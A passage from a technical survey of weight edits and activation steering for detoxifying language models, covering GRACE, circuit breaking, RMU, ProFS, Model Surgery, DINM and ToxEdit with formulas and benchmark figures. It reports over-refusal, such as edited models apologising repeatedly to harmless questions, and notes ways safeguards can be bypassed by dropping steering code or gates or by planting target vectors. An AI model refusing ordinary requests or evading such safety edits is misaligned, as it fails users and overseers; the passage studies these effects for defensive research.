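In a model that writes text, GRACE substitutes the stored value only at the last token of the prompt. To find each value, it starts from a random vector and uses 100 steps of gradient descent to make the model give the desired answer, much as ROME does. ROME then rewrites a matrix to produce the vector, whereas GRACE stores the vector and leaves the weights, and whatever information they contain, unchanged.

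A larger radius lets an edit cover more rewordings of its prompt, but the edit also interferes with more unrelated prompts. When a new edit falls close to an old one, GRACE adjusts the radii. Suppose every radius starts at 1 and a new activation lies 1.6 from an existing key, so the two regions would overlap. If both edits have the same target answer, GRACE adds no entry and enlarges the old radius to 2. If the answers differ, it adds the new entry and sets both radii to 0.8, half the distance between the keys.

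Edits that share an answer can therefore share an entry. The codebook held 137 keys after 1,000 question-answering edits to a small T5 model. It held 1,341 keys after 1,392 edits that trained GPT2-XL to replace false sentences in biographies written by GPT-3, each with a different correct sentence. Edits that remove private addresses could all use the same refusal as their answer, but prompts for different people's addresses may produce activations too far apart to share a key.

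### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking trains the distinction between harmful and harmless text into the weights, so it needs no gate while the model runs. Zou and colleagues start with two copies of a model, one frozen and one with adapters. They also prepare a circuit breaker set x_s of harmful requests and replies, written by another language model without safety training, and a retain set x_r of ordinary conversations.

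The method is harder to apply to a model that already refuses harmful requests, because a refusal doesn't produce the activations that the method is meant to change. For such models, some training examples omit the harmful request and contain only the harmful reply. The retain set also includes refusals, so that training doesn't weaken the model's existing tendency to refuse.

The rerouting loss compares the two copies on harmful text:

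L_s = ReLU(cos(rep_frozen(x_s), rep_trained(x_s)))

Here rep stands for the activations at the chosen layers, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Before training, the two copies of the model are identical, so the cosine between their activations is 1. Training lowers it until the new activation is at right angles to the old one. Without the ReLU, training would continue towards a cosine of −1, the opposite of the original direction, and there is no reason to think that direction is safer.

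The retain loss is the distance between the copies on ordinary text:

L_r = ‖rep_frozen(x_r) − rep_trained(x_r)‖₂

The total loss is c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r, with weights that change over the T steps of training:

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

This α is a loss weight, not a steering strength. For Llama-3, α = 10 and T = 150, so the weight on rerouting falls from almost 10 to 5 while the weight on retention rises from almost 0 to 5. The two weights always add up to α, so changing α scales the whole loss without altering the balance between its parts. The schedule sets that balance and never weights retention more heavily than rerouting.

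Zou and colleagues computed the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained adapters in all linear layers from 0 to 20, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. They then checked where the change appeared by giving Llama-3 the opening words of a harmful reply. The trained model's activations turned away from their original direction from layer 10 onwards, before it generated any tokens, but were almost unchanged at layer 5. The activations also often grew much longer, which the loss does not require because cosine similarity does not depend on length.

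In results from 2024, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. These figures are averages over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by less than 1%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3.

A model with circuit breakers may respond to a harmful request with nonsense instead of an apology. This outcome is intended, although Dong and colleagues would count a repetitive reply as a failure. The method's stated aim is to send harmful activations towards "incoherent or refusal representations", and the researchers used perplexity as well as key phrases to detect refusals by these models.

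It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires changing the activations. As an alternative, Zou and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect harmful activations and replaced the reply with a refusal whenever it found them. With this detector, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 14.3% of the time on average across five kinds of test, compared with 11.2% for circuit breaking and 80.6% for the original model. However, the attackers didn't try to deceive the detector, so this comparison probably overstates the detector's effectiveness.

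How well circuit breaking generalises depends on the harmful examples used in training. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities protected against other categories better than training on cybercrime alone. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) used circuit breaking to make a model refuse anything outside one task, such as sentiment analysis. It worked better than ordinary fine-tuning when the training examples of requests to refuse covered few kinds, but worse when they covered many. They also found circuit breaking particularly sensitive to its hyperparameters.

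### RMU

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed RMU to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. Their benchmark measures such knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions. Like circuit breaking, RMU uses one set of texts to forget and one to retain, and it also penalises changes to activations on the retain set. It differs in where it sends the activations on unwanted text. Zou and colleagues write its forget loss as

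‖rep_trained(x) − αu‖₂

where u is a random direction, drawn once, and α is a large constant. Circuit breaking only requires the new activation to be at right angles to the old one, whatever its length. RMU fixes a single destination, including how far away it is. According to Zou and colleagues, this makes α hard to tune, and training with RMU's loss failed to converge when they tried it in place of their own.

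Later work criticises RMU on other grounds. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs activations without accounting for which features of a text carry the hazardous knowledge. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) adds that nobody can tell from the changed weights what the model has unlearned, and that calculating gradients over both sets of text takes a lot of compute. These criticisms also apply to circuit breaking.

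An earlier version of the WMDP paper describes a method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), which derived the direction from a pair of prompts instead of choosing it at random. Li and colleagues gave the model the prompts "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and subtracted the second activation from the first. They then trained the model so that its activations on hazardous text moved by a multiple of that difference. They computed the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it. CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%.

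Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set instead of the harmless biology papers they had also collected. Unlearning worked better when the retain set was nothing like the text to forget, since the model could relearn the same things from similar material. Such a retain set is harder to find for personal data. In K-Bench, for example, the records to keep have exactly the same form as the records to forget.

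### Side behaviours of the target direction

If RMU works by sending activations somewhere unhelpful, the choice of destination might seem unimportant. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, found that it can change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. They trained models to forget the WMDP material with the loss

L = α_f‖h_trained(x_f) − (h_frozen(x_f) + c·w)‖² + α_r‖h_trained(x_r) − h_frozen(x_r)‖²

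averaged over the texts x_f to forget and x_r to retain. The vector w is either random or stands for a concept, and c sets how far to push. Apart from how they obtain the direction, this is CUT's loss. For truthfulness, they trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones and used its direction as w. The table gives accuracy in percent, with TruthfulQA as a test of whether the model repeats common misconceptions.

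| Model and target direction | WMDP (lower is better) | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before unlearning | 54.4 | 58.4 | 39.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, random | 25.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, truth | 28.2 | 54.9 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B, before unlearning | 55.7 | 59.6 | 28.2 |
| Mistral-7B, random | 25.5 | 53.6 | 28.6 |
| Mistral-7B, truth | 25.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 |

Both directions removed the hazardous knowledge about equally well, but only the truth direction raised the TruthfulQA score. The probe was trained on half of the TruthfulQA questions, so the gain may partly reflect that benchmark's question style.

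When the target was a direction from negative to positive sentiment, Zephyr-7B recognised only 43.9% of negative film reviews as negative, down from 82.5%. With a random direction, it still recognised 77.1%. The sentiment direction thus affected the model's handling of text unrelated to the biological weapons material it was meant to forget, probably because the retain loss protects activations only on text like the retain set, which was again Wikipedia.

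Random directions avoid this because they almost never line up with a concept. For a random unit vector u and a concept vector w in d dimensions, Dang and colleagues prove that

P(|u·w| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − 2exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

Mistral-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the chance of an overlap greater than 0.05 is at most 1.2%. For the same reason, removing a random direction has little effect. Training Zephyr-7B to project out a random vector only lowered its WMDP score to 50.2%. Projecting out the truth direction lowered it to 32.9%, but also cut the TruthfulQA score from 39.0% to 26.1%.

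The random vector also has to stay fixed throughout training. If training draws a new one at every step, the pushes cancel out and the activations stay roughly where they were. In the circuit-breaking paper, Zou and colleagues tried a new random target at each step. Training failed when the targets were centred on zero but worked when all their coordinates were positive. Cancellation may explain the difference, since random positive vectors share an average direction and their pushes would add up.

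For detoxification, developers can use these findings to choose what replaces the unwanted text, for example by making a direction associated with refusal the target. The findings also mean that anyone who supplies the target vector can change a model's behaviour in ways that a test of forgetting wouldn't detect.

### Settings for each method

Every one of these methods leaves several decisions to the user. The table lists the main ones, with values from the papers discussed above.

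| Method | What the user chooses | Published values |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means steering | Contrasting texts, layer, strength α, tokens to change, how to combine vector and activation | No standard values |
| Reading and contrast vectors | Texts or instructions, template, token position, layers, operation, coefficient | 5 to 128 texts, last token |
| LoRRA | Contrasting instructions, layers to train, layers for the loss, α, β, batch size, length of training | Adapters on attention weights only |
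| REACT | Prompt pairs, templates, gate threshold, weights for the editing and classifier losses | 512 pairs, threshold 0.5 |
| GRACE | Layer, starting radius, distance measure, token to replace, gradient steps | Euclidean distance, last prompt token, 100 steps |
| Circuit breaking | Both text sets, layers for the loss, layers with adapters, α, learning rate, steps, batch size | Layers 10 and 20, adapters in layers 0 to 20, α of 5 (Mistral) or 10 (Llama-3), 150 steps, batches of 16 |
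| RMU | Both text sets, target vector and its scale, layer for the loss, layers to train, weight of the retain loss | In CUT, three trained layers and Wikipedia as the retain set |

Some papers understate how many settings the user must choose. Hartvigsen and colleagues call the starting radius the "sole parameter" in GRACE, but the user must also choose the layer, and a radius that works in one layer may not suit another where activations are longer or shorter. With REACT, the user doesn't choose α but must choose loss weights, which determine the α that training finds.

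The published values also sometimes change when the task changes slightly. When Zou and colleagues applied circuit breaking to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a version of Mistral that also accepts images, they kept α at 5 but moved the loss to layer 16 and trained adapters only in layers 14 to 16.

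## When an activation change and a weight change are equivalent

LoRRA and circuit breaking train a model's weights to produce an activation change. For simpler interventions, matrix algebra gives the equivalent weight change exactly, so no training is needed.

### Removing a direction

A feed-forward block's output is Wk, where k is its list of coefficients. Suppose v is a vector of length 1 that points towards toxicity, and an engineer wants to remove it from the output while the model runs. The output contains v in the amount v·(Wk), so the result is

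Wk − (v·Wk)v = (I − vvᵀ)(Wk) = P(Wk), where P = I − vvᵀ

Matrix multiplication is associative, so P(Wk) = (PW)k for every k. The engineer can therefore multiply W by P once, save the product as the new weights, and get the same output without added code.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (4, 0), and let k = (1, 1). The output Wk is (3, 4). With v = (1, 0), P sets the first coordinate to zero, which changes the output to (0, 4). If we instead replace W with PW, the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (4, 0) and also maps k to (0, 4).

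However, activation steering usually acts on the residual stream, which also contains the output of earlier blocks. If the stream is (2, 1) before this block, it is (5, 5) afterwards. Projecting the stream gives (0, 5), but editing W gives (2, 1) + (0, 4) = (2, 5). To match a projection applied to the stream at every step, the engineer has to multiply P into every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings and the output matrices of the attention blocks.

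An activation change can also go into the matrix that multiplies the activation. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) describes a projection that weakens a toxic subspace (a set of several directions) in the model's hidden states. It proves that the next-token scores do not change when the hidden state has no component in that subspace. It contrasts this with editing the output matrix, which would have to satisfy many constraints to preserve the same scores. But if the intervention comes immediately before the output matrix E, the scores are E(I − βQ)h, where h is the hidden state, Q projects onto the toxic subspace, and β is the strength of the intervention. An engineer could save E(I − βQ) as the new output matrix and it would satisfy all those constraints automatically, so the advantage comes from using a projection, whether it acts on activations or weights.

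### Adding a constant vector

Some blocks also add a bias b, a learned vector that is the same for every input. Steering the output by αv gives

Wk + b + αv = Wk + (b + αv)

which is the same as changing the bias from b to b + αv. This also holds for the residual stream, since anything the block adds to its output reaches the stream unchanged. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses this to place several methods in one scheme. Local fine-tuning changes both W and b, adapters of the common LoRA type change only W, and activation steering changes only b.

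The two changes are equivalent only if the steering is applied at every token, because a bias acts at every token. The model must also have a bias to change. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the feed-forward blocks in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and it has no bias term, so an engineer would have to add one as a new parameter. A change to W cannot replace the bias, because doubling k doubles the effect of any change to W but not the effect of a bias.

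Removing a direction and adding a vector are both special cases of a linear change, which multiplies the output by a matrix M and adds a vector c. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) scales the steering by how much of the concept each input contains, with a coefficient of −1 to remove it. This rule is still linear, even though the size of the correction depends on the input. ReFT (Representation Fine-Tuning) learns the matrix and the vector by training. *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) rewrites ReFT's formula as a "weight" multiplied by the activation plus a "bias".

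| Change to a block's output y = Wk + b, at every token | Equivalent change to the block's weights |
|---|---|
| Remove v: Py | W → PW, b → Pb |
| Rescale v: y + λ(v·y)v | W → (I + λvvᵀ)W, b → (I + λvvᵀ)b |
| Add αv | b → b + αv |
| Any linear change: My + c | W → MW, b → Mb + c |
| Add αv only when a classifier detects toxicity | None in W and b alone |

### ProFS

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, use the projection identity for detoxification. Their method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), finds toxic directions in the activations and removes them from the weights:

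1. Run the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, and record an activation for each sentence at every layer from L₀ upwards. At each layer, subtract the non-toxic activation from the toxic one. The differences form the rows of a matrix T₀.
2. Average the non-toxic activations to get a vector μ, and remove its direction from every row: T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
3. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to T. SVD finds perpendicular directions in order of how strongly they appear across the rows. Keep the top r directions, v₁ to vᵣ.
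4. In each of these layers, replace the second feed-forward matrix W with (I − v₁v₁ᵀ − … − vᵣvᵣᵀ)W.

The method assumes that an activation is roughly a sum of four parts, which represent common words, the topic, toxicity and noise. The two sentences in a pair should share a topic, so the subtraction cancels it, and step 2 removes the part for common words. In GPT-2, the top two directions at layer 14 corresponded to swear words and insults. The third corresponded to words like "disclaimer" and "opinion", and the fourth to words like "nation" and "globalization", so the topics had not cancelled completely. Removing all four directions would have affected ordinary vocabulary. Uppaal and colleagues removed two directions from GPT-2 and ten from each of the larger models, generally using 500 pairs.

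ProFS is less sensitive to wrong labels than difference-of-means steering should be. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of one row of T₀, which doesn't change the directions SVD finds. ProFS reduced toxicity almost as well when half the pairs had the wrong labels, whereas the differences used for steering would largely cancel when averaged.

By the projection identity, editing a model with ProFS has exactly the same effect as removing the toxic directions from the output of each edited feed-forward block. Toxic content from the attention blocks or earlier layers stays in the residual stream. The edited model needs no extra computation. The survey by Si and colleagues lists extra deployment overhead for every method that edits activations, but none for ProFS. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) describes a later method that makes the same kind of edit with a single subspace for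 the whole model, built from directions that overlap with a toxic vocabulary.

Uppaal and colleagues also interpret ProFS as a less noisy version of one DPO step. They show that, in a simplified one-layer model, the first DPO update uses an average of toxic and non-toxic activations, each combined with the vector for an output token. In a real model, DPO's first updates overlapped substantially with the ProFS subspace, and more than a random matrix did.

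### Model Surgery

*Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a toxic direction in the activations but applies it to a different matrix. The method averages a model's activations over all the tokens in a text and trains a linear probe on the averages to classify the text as toxic or non-toxic, which it did with 89.75% accuracy on test data. It then uses the probe's toxic direction w to edit the key vectors kᵢ, which set the coefficients mᵢ.

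The method selects the keys that point most nearly opposite to w and adds αw to each of them. In LLaMA2-7B, this changes 16,384 of the 352,256 keys, or about 67 million numbers. With mᵢ = σ(x·kᵢ) as before, the edit changes the coefficient to

mᵢ = σ(x·(kᵢ + αw)) = σ(x·kᵢ + α(x·w))

This weight edit is the same as adding α(x·w) to the input of σ while the model runs. Suppose α = 1, x·kᵢ = −2, and σ is ReLU, so the original coefficient is zero. If x is strongly toxic, with x·w = 3, the input to σ and the coefficient both become 1. If x·w = 0.5, the input to σ is −1.5 and the coefficient stays at zero. A fixed weight edit can therefore change the coefficient only when x contains enough of the toxic direction.

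The algebra does not show that the newly active value vectors reduce toxicity. Model Surgery selects keys by their direction and does not check what the matching value vectors promote. LLaMA2 also uses gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply the coefficient by a second factor that can be negative, so a newly active value vector may push the output in either direction. Wang, Yue and colleagues considered switching off the vectors that contribute to toxic output, but chose to activate inactive ones because that worked better in their experiments.

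### Equivalence to first order

These exact results cover changes after a block's last matrix. A change before the block passes through the non-linear function, so a weight change can generally match it only approximately. Adila and colleagues work this out to first order, which means that they keep effects proportional to the size of the change and ignore effects proportional to its square. For a simple block y = W₂φ(W₁h), a small change Δh to the activation gives

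Δy ≈ W₂DW₁Δh

and small changes to the weights give

Δy ≈ W₂D(ΔW₁)h + (ΔW₂)φ(W₁h)

D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of φ at the current input. Apart from the ΔW₂ term, the two expressions agree when W₁Δh = (ΔW₁)h. Steering after the block can reproduce that term, but steering before the block generally cannot. The same comparison holds for the gated blocks in current models.

In a Llama model, the feed-forward output accounted for only 40% to 70% of the size of a layer's total output. Adila and colleagues therefore steered the full residual stream after each layer. They trained a module at every layer to compute a shift based on the current activation, and tested the method on six reasoning benchmarks with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, although the modules had only about 0.04% as many parameters as the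 model.

These modules are more flexible than a steering vector because the shift they produce varies with the input. The experiments also included a simpler version, closer to ordinary steering, that trains single vectors instead of matrices. Its average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. None of the experiments involved toxicity or private data.

Adila and colleagues warn that the link is "local and first-order" and may fail for large changes. In the Model Surgery example, the shift of 3 raises the coefficient from 0 to 1, but the first-order formula predicts no effect because the slope of the ReLU function is zero at −2. Detoxification often needs large changes, such as reversing the model's response to a harmful request, so results for small changes may not apply.

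Even without the approximation, the skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, makes the two kinds of change differ. For example, a block that returns x + ReLU(x) outputs 2 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1. Changing the weight on the ReLU term from 1 to −1 makes these outputs 0 and −1. Linear steering, which here multiplies the whole output by a constant, cannot produce both values, because the constant that turns 2 into 0 also turns −1 into 0.

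Combining the two kinds of change should therefore achieve more than either alone, and Adila and colleagues report gains of up to 3.8 points. That figure appears to come from comparing the combination with a smaller LoRA adapter on one benchmark. The combination scored 88.5% on that benchmark, while a larger LoRA adapter, with slightly more trainable parameters than the combination, scored 88.4%.

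### Where the equivalence ends

A gate such as those in GRACE and REACT switches abruptly. It may leave an activation y unchanged but shift both 2y and 3y by the same vector d. No linear change can do this, because its shift grows in equal steps. If the shift is zero at y and d at 2y, it must be 2d at 3y. In *Learning to Steer* (2025), a small non-linear network computes a different steering vector for each input, which no fixed bias can reproduce. An engineer can build such a gate or network into the model, but this adds components instead of only editing existing weights.

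Liu, Li and colleagues show why a gate can be useful for editing facts. Suppose an edit has to move one activation by 5 units to give a new answer. To cover rewordings of the question, it must also move every activation within 1 unit of the original to within 1 unit of the target. If the edit is linear, the shift can then vary by at most 2 units for each unit of distance. The activation for an unrelated fact 1.5 units away therefore moves by at least 5 − 3 = 2 units. If moving it by more than 0.5 units changes the model's answer, the edit damages that fact. This argument depends only on linearity, so it also applies to weight edits that act as a linear change to the block's output.

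Their own method, BaFT (Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning), multiplies the shift along each direction by a number between 0 and 1, which it computes from the activation. For single edits to LLaMA2-7B-Chat on one set of false facts, BaFT and ReFT both always produced the new answer. The score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged was 0.81 for BaFT, 0.78 for ReFT and 0.52 for ROME. ReFT and BaFT also act only on the reply and the last three tokens of the prompt, and a weight edit cannot be restricted in this way. This restriction may explain more of their advantage over ROME than BaFT's scaling does, though the methods also differ in other ways.

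Operators can switch run-time steering off, or use it for only some requests. Si and colleagues cite quick rollback as a benefit of methods that need no training. An added bias is also easy to undo by subtracting it, but undoing a projection in the weights requires a saved copy of the original W, because PW no longer contains the part that P removed. In the worked example, the projection replaced the row (1, 2) with (0, 0), and the original row can't be recovered from those zeros.

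Under Deeb and Roger's definition, run-time steering deletes no private data, even if the model's output is identical to that of an edited model. The matrix PW does lose information, but other matrices may still hold it. People who download a model can also leave out the steering code. A weight edit comes with the model, although further training may weaken it.

It is still unknown whether activation changes can achieve everything that weight changes can. Liu, Li and colleagues list this as an open question about BaFT, since a model may be able to learn some knowledge through weight changes but not activation changes. In one sense, a suitable shift always exists, namely the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original model's. Adila and colleagues use this difference as a theoretical target. But calculating it requires the fine-tuned model, and nobody has shown that a small module can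 always learn to compute the shift from the original activations alone.

### Effects on real text

The identity P(Wk) = (PW)k holds for any direction v, so it doesn't show that v represents toxicity, that later layers won't restore what P removed, or that the model will still write sensible text. Uppaal and colleagues tested ProFS on GPT-2 without step 2, so the edit also removed the direction for common words. The toxicity score fell to 9.91%, compared with 26.83% for the full method, but perplexity rose from 32.50 to 94.89. The model completed "The quick brown fox" with "urchin" and a garbled Latin name.

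## Comparisons on toxic and harmful output

Researchers measure an edit's effect on generated text by scoring the edited model's replies, usually with a classifier. Most studies test only one family of methods. They compare parameter edits with each other or with ordinary fine-tuning, or they compare steering with prompting or with other kinds of steering. High scores can be misleading, because some of the edits that reduced harmful replies the most also made models repeat one word or refuse harmless requests.

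### SafeEdit and DINM

Later studies of detoxifying edits build on SafeEdit, which Wang and colleagues released in 2024. GPT-4 wrote the harmful questions in its nine unsafe categories, and also the safe replies. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, supplied the unsafe replies. For each test case, the researchers edit a model on one harmful question combined with one attack prompt, and check whether it now answers that input safely. They then test how far the edit generalises by giving the model:

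- the harmful question alone
- the same question with another attack prompt
- another question with the same attack prompt
- another question with another attack prompt

The table compares DINM, which retrains one feed-forward matrix on a single example, with FT-L, MEND and Ext-Sub. MEND uses an auxiliary network to compute the weight change. Ext-Sub isolates the faults of an "anti-expert" model and subtracts them from the model being edited. For each method, the table gives the percentage of safe replies and, in the last column, accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

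| Model and edit | Edited attack | New question and new attack | Average of the four generalisation tests | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, unedited | 44.4 | 21.2 | 43.5 | 55.2 |
| FT-L | 97.7 | 38.8 | 68.1 | 55.7 |
| Ext-Sub | not applicable | 46.8 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| MEND | 92.9 | 30.9 | 62.5 | 55.3 |
| DINM | 96.0 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 53.4 |
| Mistral-7B, unedited | 41.3 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 51.2 |
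| FT-L | 69.9 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| Ext-Sub | not applicable | 41.8 | 53.1 | 49.7 |
| MEND | 88.7 | 56.4 | 66.1 | 54.8 |
| DINM | 95.4 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 47.5 |

Wang and colleagues print higher averages for FT-L (74.0 and 57.4), but those also include the score on the edited attack.

DINM generalised much better than the other edits, but a good part of its advantage came from the fixed instruction it adds to every query. When both the question and the attack prompt were new, the instruction alone produced 55.3% safe replies from LLaMA2 and 74.8% from Mistral. The weight edit alone produced 52.2% and 60.6%, only about five and four points more than the best rival edit. DINM needed both parts to reach the scores in the table.

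Wang and colleagues also found that an edit in one category, such as offensive language, could protect against another, such as physical harm. They took this as evidence of generalisation, but a model that had learned to refuse almost everything would produce the same result. Later tests of DINM on harmless requests make that explanation plausible.

On a separate test set, LLaMA2 gave 92.2% safe replies after DINM, 84.2% after DPO and 81.3% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on safe replies. For Mistral, the figures were 97.1%, 93.7% and 87.5%. Each figure averages two of the tests, the harmful question alone and the new question with a new attack. DINM used one training example, whereas DPO and SFT needed a large dataset.

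But Mistral's question-answering score also fell from 51.2% to 10.3% after SFT and 6.1% after DPO, compared with 42.9% after DINM. On LLaMA2, the score stayed above 50% with all three methods. Such a large drop on only one model suggests that the training settings did not suit Mistral, and that these figures are a poor guide to how SFT and DPO perform when well tuned.

### Toxic continuations

Other studies use the older meaning of detoxification and score the model's continuations of a text. Uppaal and colleagues found that ProFS, which projects toxic directions out of the weights, substantially reduced toxicity in GPT2-medium with as few as 50 examples. DPO needed orders of magnitude more data for a similar reduction. Increasing the share of wrong labels made the model trained with DPO more toxic but hardly affected ProFS.

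Steering can also work with little data. *LinEAS* (2025) describes a method that learns to match a model's activations on 32 toxic sentences to those on 32 non-toxic ones. It reduced toxicity consistently in four models, whereas prompting was ineffective and raised one of the toxicity scores. The comparison also included ReFT, several other steering methods, and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning on the same sentences, which changes weights but isn't a targeted edit. The reinforcement learning used one of the scoring classifiers as its reward, so it trained directly on part of the test.

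Of these studies, only Model Surgery compares a targeted weight edit with activation steering on the same model and the same toxic prompts. Wang, Yue and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B with prompts from a difficult part of RealToxicityPrompts and from ToxiGen, a machine-written collection built around implicit hate speech. In the table, lower is better for the two toxicity scores and perplexity. General ability is an average over tests of mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and question answering in several languages.

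| Method | What it changes | RealToxicityPrompts (%) | ToxiGen (%) | General ability (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 | 6.10 |
| DPO | Weights, by training | 8.5 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 6.67 |
| Task vector | Weights, by adding the difference between a tuned and an untuned model | 17.3 | 73.1 | 31.5 | 7.69 |
| Safe vector activation | Activations in chosen feed-forward units | 38.9 | 71.9 | 34.2 | 6.84 |
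| Feature subtraction | Activations after the last layer | 15.9 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.76 |
| Model Surgery | Chosen key vectors | 5.2 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 6.53 |

Lee and colleagues had tried feature subtraction on GPT2-medium, where it raised perplexity only slightly. On LLaMA2-7B, it cut toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by more than two thirds but lowered general ability by about 14 points. Model Surgery reduced toxicity further and lowered general ability by only one point. DPO lowered general ability slightly less than Model Surgery did and came close to its toxicity reduction on RealToxicityPrompts, but not on ToxiGen.

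This is weak evidence that weight edits work better than steering. Wang, Yue and colleagues designed the method that scored best, and they report feature subtraction at only one layer and one setting. The 14-point loss looks like the effect of too strong an intervention, and a smaller steering strength or an earlier layer might have avoided it. Their comparison also leaves out newer steering methods.

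Model Surgery also tests variations of its method, which show which parts matter. Replacing the toxic direction with a random one lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score only to 41.2%. Adding the toxic direction to randomly chosen keys lowered it to 15.0%, about as far as feature subtraction did, but the ToxiGen score stayed at 74.5%. The selection of keys therefore made most of the difference on implicit hate speech. Subtracting the direction from the keys that point towards it, the more obvious way to remove toxicity, left the RealToxicityPrompts score at 34.8%.

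Model Surgery gave similar results on other models, except that LLaMA2-70B remained at 67.7% on ToxiGen. Wang, Yue and colleagues also tested it on harmful requests, using a direction derived from examples of refusal and compliance. The edit raised the share of attack prompts that LLaMA2-7B-Chat refused from 64.6% to 77.4%, compared with 73.7% after fine-tuning. Reversing the sign of the edit lowered the share to 49.5%. The test did not include any steering methods.

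### Circuit breaking on harmful requests

Zou and colleagues found a large drop in successful attacks after circuit breaking. They measured success with HarmBench's classifier and checked its labels by hand. The attacks included prompts in several languages and direct changes to the activations.

They also tested models that accept images and agents that carry out tasks by calling software functions. A version of Mistral that accepts images became much more robust to images altered to make it comply with harmful requests, and did better than the unmodified model with a safety prompt. As an agent, Llama-3-8B resisted harmful requests even when the attacker forced it to begin a function call, and its score on a standard test of function calling did not fall.

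These results don't show whether circuit breaking works better than DINM or Model Surgery, because the experiments included neither. Zou and colleagues also chose their settings using attacks from HarmBench's validation set, which may have given circuit breaking an advantage on that benchmark over methods tuned on other data. Most importantly, circuit breaking may make a model produce nonsense, which HarmBench counts as a failed attack.

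### ToxEdit and harmless requests

Circuit breaking and DINM act on every request. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, noticed that edits such as DINM made models refuse ordinary questions, and built a method called ToxEdit that applies an edit only when the model's activations look toxic. It works as follows:

1. Record the activation at the last token of 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, at every layer, and train a linear classifier at each layer to tell them apart.
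2. Choose the layer where the classifier does best. In all three models tested, this lay between layers 10 and 15.
3. Copy the second feed-forward matrix W of that layer, and train the copy W* for a few steps to give a safe reply to a harmful prompt.
4. When the model runs, use W* if the classifier detects toxicity and W if it doesn't.

ToxEdit combines a parameter edit with a gate on the activations, like the gate in REACT. Harmless requests should never reach the edited copy, W*, so ToxEdit omits the loss that DINM uses to preserve other behaviour. The original W stays in the model, so anyone who controls the code can bypass W*.

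To measure excessive refusal, Lu and colleagues added a test to SafeEdit that they call defence locality. It scores how similar in meaning the edited model's answers to harmless requests are to the original model's, with a maximum of 100. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including those for WISE, an editing method that leaves the original parameters in place.

| Edit | Safe replies, average of the four generalisation tests (%) | Similarity on harmless requests | Fluency on harmless requests | Question answering (%) |
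|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | not applicable | 7.89 | 64.8 |
| FT-L | 90.6 | 64.7 | 6.42 | 63.0 |
| WISE | 78.1 | 61.4 | 5.64 | 63.0 |
| DINM | 99.4 | 3.9 | 1.20 | 63.0 |
| ToxEdit | 98.6 | 95.4 | 8.07 | 62.7 |
| ToxEdit with no detector | 99.3 | 6.7 | 2.47 | 57.3 |

DINM's answers to harmless requests had almost nothing in common with the original model's. When asked what someone should eat when ill, it apologised and then repeated the apology. DINM would still look almost perfect here by the original SafeEdit measures, because it gave safe replies to nearly every attack and lost less than two points in question answering. Its similarity score was also very low on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, at 13.6, but reached 66.2 on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

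ToxEdit's advantage comes from its gate, because without it the edit does about as much damage as DINM (last row of the table). How well the gate works depends on its training examples. When Lu and colleagues trained it on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from outside SafeEdit, it still blocked nearly all attacks, but similarity on harmless requests fell to about 65, no better than FT-L. Removing the safety prompt that ToxEdit places before each request lowered similarity to 74.8 and the share of safe replies to the edited attack from 97.8% to 81.3%.

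ToxEdit also made the models slightly worse at question answering and summarisation in most cases, which Lu and colleagues attribute to remaining refusals. Their similarity score also falls when an answer is different but equally helpful, so a rate of needless refusals would have been easier to interpret.

### Repetition that counts as safe

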